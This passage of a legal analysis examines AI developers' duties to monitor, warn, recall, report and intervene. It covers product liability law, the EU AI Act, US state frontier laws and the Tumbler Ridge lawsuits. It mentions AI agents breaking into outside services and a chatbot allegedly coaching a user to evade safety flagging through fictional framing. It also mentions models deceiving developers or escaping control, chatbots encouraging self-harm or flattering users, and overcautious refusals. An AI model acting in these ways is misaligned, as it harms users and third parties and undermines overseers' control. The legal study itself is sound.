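Manufacturers dislike the rule. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) reports that the two professors who drafted the Restatement called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", presumably because products can stay in use for decades. But courts still apply the rule to ordinary products. The State Bar of Michigan's *Hoeker v. Arba Int'l, LLC* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Michigan appeal court allowed a cyclist to pursue a claim over an e-bike whose front forks had buckled on a speed bump, because the seller had received earlier complaints about damaged forks.

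Section 11, on recalls, is far narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily, and then only if it carries the recall out carelessly. Bexis (2024), on a blog that sides with drug and device makers, quotes the section and dismisses claims that a company should have recalled its product sooner. The tone is partisan, but the reading of section 11 is right. Oddly, without a government order, a developer that began to withdraw a dangerous model and forgot some of its customers could be liable under this section, while one that never began could not.

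Together, the two sections leave a gap that matters a great deal for AI. The owners of the Buicks wanted brakes that worked, so a warning would have largely protected them. But someone who believes that a chatbot is revealing cosmic secrets to him may take a warning as further proof that the secrets are real, and someone who wants help with an attack may welcome a warning that the model is good at providing it. In such cases the third condition isn't met, so section 10 doesn't require the developer to warn the user. Section 11 doesn't require it to withdraw the model either. A victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence or on the continuing-risk rule, which requires reasonable care and isn't limited to warnings.

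### Monitoring products in Germany

German courts have gone further, deriving a duty to monitor products from the Civil Code's general rule on careless injury. A maker must collect and examine the complaints it receives, and must also follow accident reports and scientific publications. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, heard a claim about a motorcyclist who had died on a Honda fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. It held that a motorcycle maker must also watch for dangers from combining its product with other companies' accessories. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to monitor what happens when its model is connected to other firms' tools.

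The court also considered when a warning is not enough. In 2008 an insurer wanted the maker of electrically adjustable care beds to pay for refitting them. The court refused because a maker has to protect people from the danger, which a warning often does, but doesn't necessarily have to supply a better bed. It said, however, that a maker may have to do more if there is reason to think that users can't judge the danger even after a clear warning, or that they will ignore the warning and endanger other people. These exceptions resemble the cases of an AI user who is losing touch with reality and one who is planning an attack.

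Germany's best-known court decision on recalls came in a criminal case in 1990. In late 1980 a company that made shoe and leather care products began receiving reports that people had fallen ill after using its sprays. They coughed, ran fevers and struggled to breathe, and some had fluid in their lungs and needed intensive care. In May 1981 the managing directors met to discuss the reports, and the company's chief chemist told them that tests had found no poisonous ingredient. The directors decided to improve the warnings on the cans and to recall the sprays only if further tests revealed a real defect, and more people then fell ill.

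The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the directors' convictions for causing bodily harm, negligently at first and intentionally after the meeting. The directors had acted by continuing to sell cans after the meeting, so liability for those cans required no special duty. For cans already in the shops, they had failed to act, so liability required a duty to recall. The court held that this duty arose because the company had put dangerous sprays on the market. A hosted model resembles the cans that the company kept selling. Published weights resemble the cans already in the shops, except that the weights cannot be returned.

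The decision also bears on the German dispute over whether the earlier conduct has to be wrong. The court required a breach of duty but found one in the danger itself, because customers don't have to put up with a spray that makes them seriously ill. It didn't require the directors to have been careless when the company first sold the spray. Critics object that this uses hindsight to turn a blameless sale into a breach. They have a point, but the result seems right, since the directors' real failing was their response to the reports.

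Scientists never identified the harmful substance. The court thought it enough that the sprays had made people ill and that nothing else could explain the illnesses. Developers often can't say why a model behaves as it does, and on this reasoning they couldn't put off a decision until their researchers had found the cause. The court also held that a director couldn't escape liability by arguing that his colleagues would have outvoted him. The case doesn't help with a product that many people would badly miss, because nobody is much worse off without a particular leather spray.

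### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

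A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) of the directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. For example, a company might launch a companion chatbot in Austria in January 2027 and release an update in June that makes the chatbot encourage self-harm. If the chatbot then persuades a user to injure herself in July, the company is liable even if it tested the update carefully.

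The company could try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. But it would have to show this for the whole period in which the product was in its control, as well as at launch. If experts could have found the fault by early July, the defence fails even if they couldn't have found it in January. So the directive gives developers a strong reason to keep looking for faults, although it contains no general duty to monitor.

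The directive doesn't require developers to fix the faults either, and its preamble states that it imposes no obligation to provide updates. The directive gives injured people a right to compensation, so a developer could leave a dangerous model running and pay for the injuries if that cost less than withdrawing it. The scope of the rule on missing updates is also unsettled. Article 11 refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could cover a patch that stops a chatbot from reinforcing users' delusions, but the preamble mainly discusses security flaws that hackers could exploit.

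Strangers do surprisingly well under these rules. Anyone who suffers damage can claim, whether or not they used the product, and under Article 13 a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. If a model's weak safeguards count as a defect and helped an attacker, the developer couldn't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker, though the victim would still have to establish the causal link. (If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts it.)

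The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or invasions of privacy. It also doesn't treat information as a product, and its preamble gives the contents of an e-book as an example. A developer may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The argument seems weak for a system that composes its advice for a particular user, but courts have yet to decide the point.

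The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive's original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them.

A directive generally binds companies only through national law, and EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the laws this one requires. In June, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries, including Germany, had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft. For a while, a victim's rights may depend on where she lives. Britain is further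 behind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products, but the commission does not expect to make its final recommendations until late 2027.

### Does more control bring more responsibility?

In a 2014 article on "proximity-driven liability", the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that companies are getting closer to their products and the people who use them, with more information about them, more access to them and more control over them. His main example was the connected car. He argued that courts could therefore come to expect more of companies, both when they sell a product and afterwards.

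Section 10 shows how this might work, because every one of its conditions is easier to meet when a company stays in contact with its product and users. General Motors said that it didn't know who owned its cars, but a chatbot company usually has a list of accounts. It can put a warning on a user's screen within minutes and at almost no cost. It also has records of what its product has done. Mukherjee and Chang compare these records to the radios in a case about tugboats, where a court decided that operators should have used radios to hear storm warnings even though this wasn't yet industry custom. They argue that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments likewise creates a duty to act on them. Their argument goes too far if it requires a company to notice every line in billions of records, but it's reasonable to expect the company to search them.

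The case against recalls also gets weaker. The judges in *Gregory* worried about the expense of finding and refitting machines scattered across the country, but a developer has nothing to find when the model is on its own servers. The main cost left is the loss to people who rely on the model, which a court could weigh as it would in any negligence case. Some limits on strict liability may not help a hosted developer either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to make manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control and possession, and a hosted model never does. (Courts are also reluctant to add new activities to those they treat as abnormally dangerous, so this may not make much practical difference.)

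Smith was describing how courts might reason, which doesn't show that they would be right. Control alone is a poor reason for a special duty, since the electricity company has some control too. A better reason is that a developer keeps control largely for its own benefit. A developer that can raise prices, add advertisements or retire a model whenever it likes can hardly claim to be a distant seller when someone gets hurt.

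If companies' liability grows with their control over a product, they have a reason to keep less control, for example by selling a model that nobody can update. The directive partly counters this incentive, because it treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If people can reasonably expect a chatbot's maker to be able to repair it, a chatbot that can't be repaired might be defective from the start.

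### Hosted, altered and open models

A hosted model is the simplest case. The developer can identify and contact most of its users and change the model they are using, so it has few excuses for failing to act under section 10 and almost none under the directive.

When another firm alters a model, responsibility may pass to that firm. Under Article 8 of the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't modify. A mechanic who worked only on a car's brakes can often prove this, but a firm that retrains a language model may find it very hard, because retraining for one purpose can change the model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended.

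The original developer can remain liable after someone else modifies its system, because modifications it authorises or consents to count as within its control. If a customer retrains a model through the developer's own service, the developer would find it hard to deny that it consented. Consent is less clear when an open-weight licence lets anyone alter the model. On a literal reading, the developer has authorised every alteration in advance, including the removal of safeguards. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to another firm's component merely by making it technically possible to add one, and a court might treat a general licence similarly.

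American product law generally limits a maker's responsibility for changes made after the sale that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains. A developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, but not every unusual thing a retrained version might do.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect a hobbyist and usually a non-profit organisation. If a firm builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the firm, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. A company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services can't be confident of the exemption, because free supply can still be commercial.

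If the exemption doesn't apply, a company that has published weights may still have "control" under the directive, because it can still publish corrected versions. It can't make anyone install them, but the preamble excludes liability for a missing security update if the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. The company would therefore have a good reason to publish a fix promptly, and would be at most risk if it had a fix and withheld it. Section 10 supports the same conclusion, since the company can still warn the firms it knows are using the weights.

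### Discouraging improvements and causing new harm

The fear in *Gregory* that post-sale duties discourage improvement is reasonable for machines that last for decades. If Cincinnati had to refit thousands of old presses every time it invented a new guard, it might choose not to invent one. AI developers have less reason to hold back improvements, since they compete by releasing better models and can often apply a safety improvement to a hosted model cheaply. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better version or an update exists, so a developer can release a safer model without admitting that the old one was defective.

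The objection is stronger for old versions that a developer keeps available because some customers depend on them. A developer required to bring each of these up to the latest standard would probably retire them sooner. A duty to repair only the faults that make an old version seriously dangerous would avoid most of these early retirements.

Updates can also do harm, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. In a 2019 article, the law professor Rebecca Crootof noted that people may also get hurt when a company remotely disables a working car, alarm system or medical implant, and she argued for expanding companies' liability for such harm. Under the directive, a developer may have to pay for a harmful update as well as for a missing one. This is less unfair than it sounds, since a surgeon can also be at fault for operating badly or for refusing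 to operate. Developers therefore have reason to try an update on a small share of users first and to keep the previous version ready to restore.

Companies should also rarely need to worry that a large repair to an older model will bring it under the new rules. Under the directive's default test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A patch that only makes a chatbot safer shouldn't qualify, but one that stops it from flattering users and makes it discourage them from seeing a doctor might.

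The test is harder to apply to an agent that keeps changing as it is used. The preamble treats a substantial change through continuous learning like any other and dates it to the moment when it actually happens, but an agent that changes a little every day may have no such moment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in the EU's wider rules on product safety, which were written on the assumption that products change in separate steps. A developer could make the test easier to apply by saving dated copies of the agent and testing each one against the last. It could also use those copies to restore an earlier version.

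## Statutes that require developers to monitor, report or act

The European Union's product liability directive makes a developer pay for a dangerous fault but doesn't order it to repair one. Legislators can also give orders directly, without waiting for somebody to get hurt and sue. Their orders to AI developers fall into four kinds:

- watch for harm once a system is in use
- tell an authority about it
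- tell the people at risk
- stop or correct the system

A law can impose a duty to monitor, report or act without imposing the other two. It might require a company to report a dangerous model within three days but let the company keep running it.

The main laws are the EU's AI Act, three American state laws on "frontier" models (those trained with more than 10^26 calculations), and a California law on companion chatbots. Canada's Parliament is also considering a bill. In the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, usually the developer.

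| Law | Trigger | Whom the company must tell | Deadline | Required action | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and business users; authorities if there is a risk | Immediately | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 72 | A high-risk system is on the market | Nobody | Throughout the system's life | Collect and analyse data on how it performs | Set by member states |
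| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 in some cases | Report and investigate | Set by member states |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | AI Office | Without undue delay | Reduce risks; track and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
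| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report; follow own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | State regulator | 72 hours | Report; follow own safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | Attorney general and emergency agency | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Report; follow own safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
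| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | The user | During the conversation | Refer the user to a crisis service | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | A user expresses an intention to harm themselves or others | The user | Immediately | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to human help | $10 million or 3% of global revenue |

### Three state laws that ask mainly for reports

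California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The duty to report depends on a "critical safety incident", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as any of four events. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in injury or death. The second is a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fourth is a catastrophe itself, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,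 or to over $1 billion of damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping control.

Hardly any of the harms people have sued developers over fit this definition. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself hasn't escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense, and a shooting that kills eight people is well below the threshold of 50. The OpenAI agents that broke into Medicare's statistics service and Hugging Face aren't known to have injured anybody, so those break-ins would probably count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

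In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that avoids investigating a worrying sign might never trigger the deadline. The report goes to state officials, and the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. The reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the people at risk. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals might hear about it only if an official decided to warn them.

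These laws come closest to requiring intervention by making large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) publish safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version passed by the chamber where it began), allows the attorney general to seek a fine if a company breaks its framework. For example, if a developer's framework promised to suspend any model within a day of losing control of it, the attorney general could seek a fine if the developer waited a week.

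But the developer writes the promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to say only that it "may consider" a suspension. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which should expose a company that ignores its own framework but can't strengthen a weak one. The fines are also modest, since a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

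### What the EU will require, and when

Article 20 of the AI Act contains the clearest duty to intervene in any of these laws. A provider that has "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate" (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). It must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using the system. The "reason to consider" wording covers a company that ignored the evidence as well as one that recognized the problem and did nothing.

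But this duty applies only when a system breaches the rules, and a system could comply with every rule and still hurt people. Article 82 lets national authorities order the provider of a compliant system to remove a risk, but the provider's duty under that article depends on the order.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about their systems for as long as the systems are in use, which makes it harder to stay ignorant of a breach. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, a provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, even without proof that the system was the cause. This threshold is sensible because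 proving that an AI system caused a particular death can take years.

Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause of the incident. This requirement could discourage quick repairs. A developer can avoid the problem by saving a copy of the faulty version before changing anything.

If a business using a system notices a serious incident and can't reach the provider, it has to take over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* counts a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours as unreachable. This rule helps when the developer has gone out of business or never assigned anyone to respond.

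None of these duties binds providers yet. The duties on most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to give time for the necessary technical standards. Companies can use standards to design systems, but they hardly need them to recognise that they should switch off a hiring tool that is rejecting every disabled applicant.

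The delay matters less for chatbots, because most of them aren't high-risk systems. That category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but doesn't normally include conversations with lonely users.

Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. It applies to general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, that are capable enough to pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health or safety. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are in this group. Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, including risks that come from how people use the model. They also have to report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them.

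The article doesn't mention withdrawal, but Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse. One user's suicide probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk, but a fault that was worsening the delusions of hundreds of thousands of users might. If the developer had published the weights, the Commission could make it stop offering them, but existing copies would remain in use.

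### Laws about chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include many general-purpose assistants. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A company without a protocol must therefore stop the service, but the law doesn't specify what a company must do if its protocol keeps failing.

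From July 2027, companies must report every year how many of these referrals they made. That figure is hard to interpret, because a high number might mean that a chatbot reliably detects people in trouble or that it attracts a lot of them. The number of users who needed a referral and didn't get one would be more useful, though a company would have to search old conversations to estimate it.

Unusually, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue and recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It doesn't require companies to tell parents or the police about anyone.

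Congress hasn't passed a similar law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants a duty to take precautions in the design, development and operation of chatbots. Including operation would extend the duty beyond release. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court over careless design or inadequate warnings. A claim about a chatbot that became dangerous only after release would fit the bill's provision on warnings better than the one on design.

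### Canada's bill after Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would require companies that run large chatbot services to take adequate measures against chatbot behaviour such as encouraging suicide or violence, or using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may cut users off from other people or from reality. If a user expresses an intention to die or to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

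This would be a stronger duty to correct an ordinary chatbot than any other law in the table imposes, because safety measures would have to remain adequate for as long as the service runs. A company that discovered in March that its safeguards fail in long conversations couldn't rely on having tested them well in January. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could order it to fix the problem. Each day of a violation would count separately, and disobeying an order could cost up to 5 per cent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. A company could defend itself by showing due diligence.

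The bill's requirements for notifying the police are much weaker. The commission would have to publish guidelines on when companies "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person, but a company that ignored them wouldn't be breaking the law. Companies would also have to publish a safety plan describing their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", so a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content either.

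British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for a clear national threshold for reporting threats. Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026) reports that the federal minister, Marc Miller, suggested a duty wasn't needed because OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and had made an "egregious human error". But *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the account didn't meet its threshold for telling the police at the time but would under its revised protocol. If so, the threshold itself was too high, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's explanation. A company that lowers its threshold can also raise it again whenever it likes.

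Regulations might still create a duty to report without a change to the bill. Section 52 would require companies to take any measures that later regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and those measures could arguably include calling the police. The commission could then work out a threshold for reporting with experts, but Parliament would not decide the most contested question. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

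The bill could change before it becomes law. In early December 2026 a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would then need to pass the House and the Senate.

### California's abandoned shutdown requirement

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went further, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Under the bill, before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and completely. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use that ability and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

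The bill would have required developers to keep the ability to stop a model, but would have let them decide when to use it. This is less than a duty to intervene, though it would have prevented a developer from claiming that it had no way to stop a system on its own servers.

The shutdown requirement alarmed people who work with open weights. An early draft seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which could have amounted to a ban on releasing large open-weight models. Legislators then limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because programmers wouldn't build on software that might be deleted. The amendment largely addressed that worry, but it also meant that a developer could have complied by switching off its own servers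 while thousands of other copies kept running.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. SB 53 followed a year later and has no shutdown requirement. It follows a policy blueprint from the governor that favoured gathering evidence and standard disclosures over prescriptive controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

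### Does obeying the law protect a developer from a lawsuit?

In most common-law courts, complying with a statute helps a defendant but isn't a complete defence. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist was thrown when his front tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track in a city street. The gap was within the width that federal regulations allowed, but it could have been narrower. The Supreme Court of Canada held the railway companies liable, because following the regulations was evidence of reasonable care but didn't replace the ordinary duty to be careful. The American rule is similar in that a company that obeys a statute can still be careless if a reasonable company would have done more.

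The AI laws mostly leave this rule unchanged. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing rights or remedies. SB 243 has a similar provision. A developer that reported a critical safety incident to Illinois on the second day and then left the model running for a month would have met its reporting duty, but a jury could still find it negligent. Congress could change this by overriding state negligence claims, as it has for some medical devices.

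A developer that breaks a statute can be easier to sue, because American courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. This rule would help the family of a suicidal user who never got the referral that SB 243 requires. The frontier laws would help claimants much less. If a developer failed to tell Illinois about a stolen model and criminals later used it to injure someone, the victim would have to show that state officials would have acted on a report in time to prevent the injury, which is very difficult.

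These laws may affect negligence claims mostly through the dated records they require, which a claimant needs to prove what a company knew. An incident report shows that the company knew of the incident by the date of the report. A published framework that promises to suspend a model lets a jury judge the company by its own standard. Some lawyers will therefore advise companies to write down as little as the law permits.

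### Are written duties better?

One advantage of a statute is that it can set a deadline in advance, whereas in a negligence case a court decides years later whether a three-week delay was too long. A statute can also require action before anyone has been hurt. It binds competitors equally, so a company that suspends a popular feature needn't fear losing users to a rival that ignores the same fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies kept only about half of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

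Bruno makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer. He says that if a company keeps its threshold for reporting conversations secret, the public can't tell whether its safety system works. He doesn't want companies to report every disturbing conversation, but his argument supports requiring them to publish their thresholds, even if legislators don't feel able to set one.

The usual objection is that vague duties with heavy penalties make companies too cautious. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that C-34 gives companies a strong incentive for this kind of caution, in ways that hurt their users, because its obligations are unclear and its fines reach 3 per cent of global revenue. This is plausible, since companies would face fines for inadequate measures against harmful content but not for refusing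 to discuss suicide with a grieving widow. The bill requires the commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes its rules, but the fine will probably matter more to a company deciding what its chatbot may discuss.

Legislators also have to describe in advance what will go wrong, and they have guessed badly so far. The frontier laws address weapons and rogue models, while most known injuries involve people talking to chatbots. The threshold of 10^26 calculations will also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

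These objections apply more strongly to laws that dictate a particular remedy than to a duty to investigate credible reports of serious harm by a fixed deadline, take some proportionate step and record the reasons for choosing it. Article 20 comes close to such a duty, since it requires an immediate response but lets the provider choose between a correction and a recall. A similar rule for chatbots would need to be triggered by harm instead of a breach of technical requirements, and to cover harm that the company should have known about.

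## Lawsuits over failures to intervene

No law in force in June 2025 clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting eight months later. The people suing the company therefore rely on negligence and product liability law. They have to persuade a judge that a developer has a legal duty to strangers once its staff have read a user's violent messages. As of 5 December 2026, the judge had not ruled on whether such a duty exists.

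A complaint is one side's account of events and does not establish what happened. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would give the claimant a legal claim. A claimant who gets past this stage can demand documents and question employees, but may still lose at trial. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. The plot remains unproven, and prosecutors had already dropped their case against her for lack of evidence. He may still win, since a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge.

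### From a banned account to 41 lawsuits

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that this was because the company hadn't found "credible and imminent planning". Global News, summarising a Mother Jones investigation, reports that OpenAI had banned the account for discussing an attack on a real, well-known mall.

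Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system to detect people who come back after a ban, but it did not detect her. O'Leary writes that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

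After the attack, OpenAI told the police what it knew. In April, Altman published a letter, quoted by DW, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, 2026). Victims' families filed seven more suits in April, and survivors filed 30 in September (The New York Times, 2026). Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then sued as well, and wants the company to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By mid-November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California.

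### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI admits that it detected the account, had people review it, and considered telling the police but decided not to. It also admits that its safeguards missed the second account. It denies that it knew ChatGPT was dangerous and ignored this, and it denies that ChatGPT drove Van Rootselaar towards the attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI can no longer keep a school shooter's disturbing ChatGPT logs secret* (2026).

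The claimants allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The survivors who sued in September accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of safety, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

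These allegations are compatible with OpenAI's account, since a company can consider a recommendation and reject it. Internal messages should show who recommended what. A rejected recommendation wouldn't by itself prove carelessness, because a sensible company might want reviewers who lean towards reporting and a manager who also considers the user's privacy. The manager's reason would matter a great deal. "The messages are violent but she names no time or place" would be a defensible reason in June 2025, but "this will look bad for us" would not.

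The contents of the second account could be more damaging to OpenAI than the June decision. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to "never get flagged again" by presenting her scenarios as fiction, and gave her detailed advice on making 3D-printed gun accessories. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI kept quiet about a dangerous person and its product also helped her hide from its own safety staff. OpenAI could answer that it didn't know she was back, but that would raise the question of whether it should have known, since it had already identified her once.

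OpenAI's acknowledgement that it would have reported the June account under its newer criteria is also awkward for the company. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove carelessness by pointing to safety measures the defendant took after an injury, since that would punish companies for improving. But O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting, and says OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in place before 10 February, the claimants can ask why nobody went back to the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter ones. Rechecking the accounts already banned for violence would have taken far less work, and been far less intrusive, than searching everybody's conversations again.

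### Did OpenAI have to warn anyone?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school attack, argued in a filing of 29 October that OpenAI had a duty like the one *Tarasoff* imposed on therapists, because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman answered in a motion filed on 18 November that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) describes the motion similarly.

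OpenAI is right that it isn't a licensed therapist, but it may still have a duty to intervene, because *Tarasoff* rested on the wider rule about special relationships. OpenAI's argument also makes it harder for the company to claim protection under the California statute that limits therapists' liability, since that statute covers only therapists.

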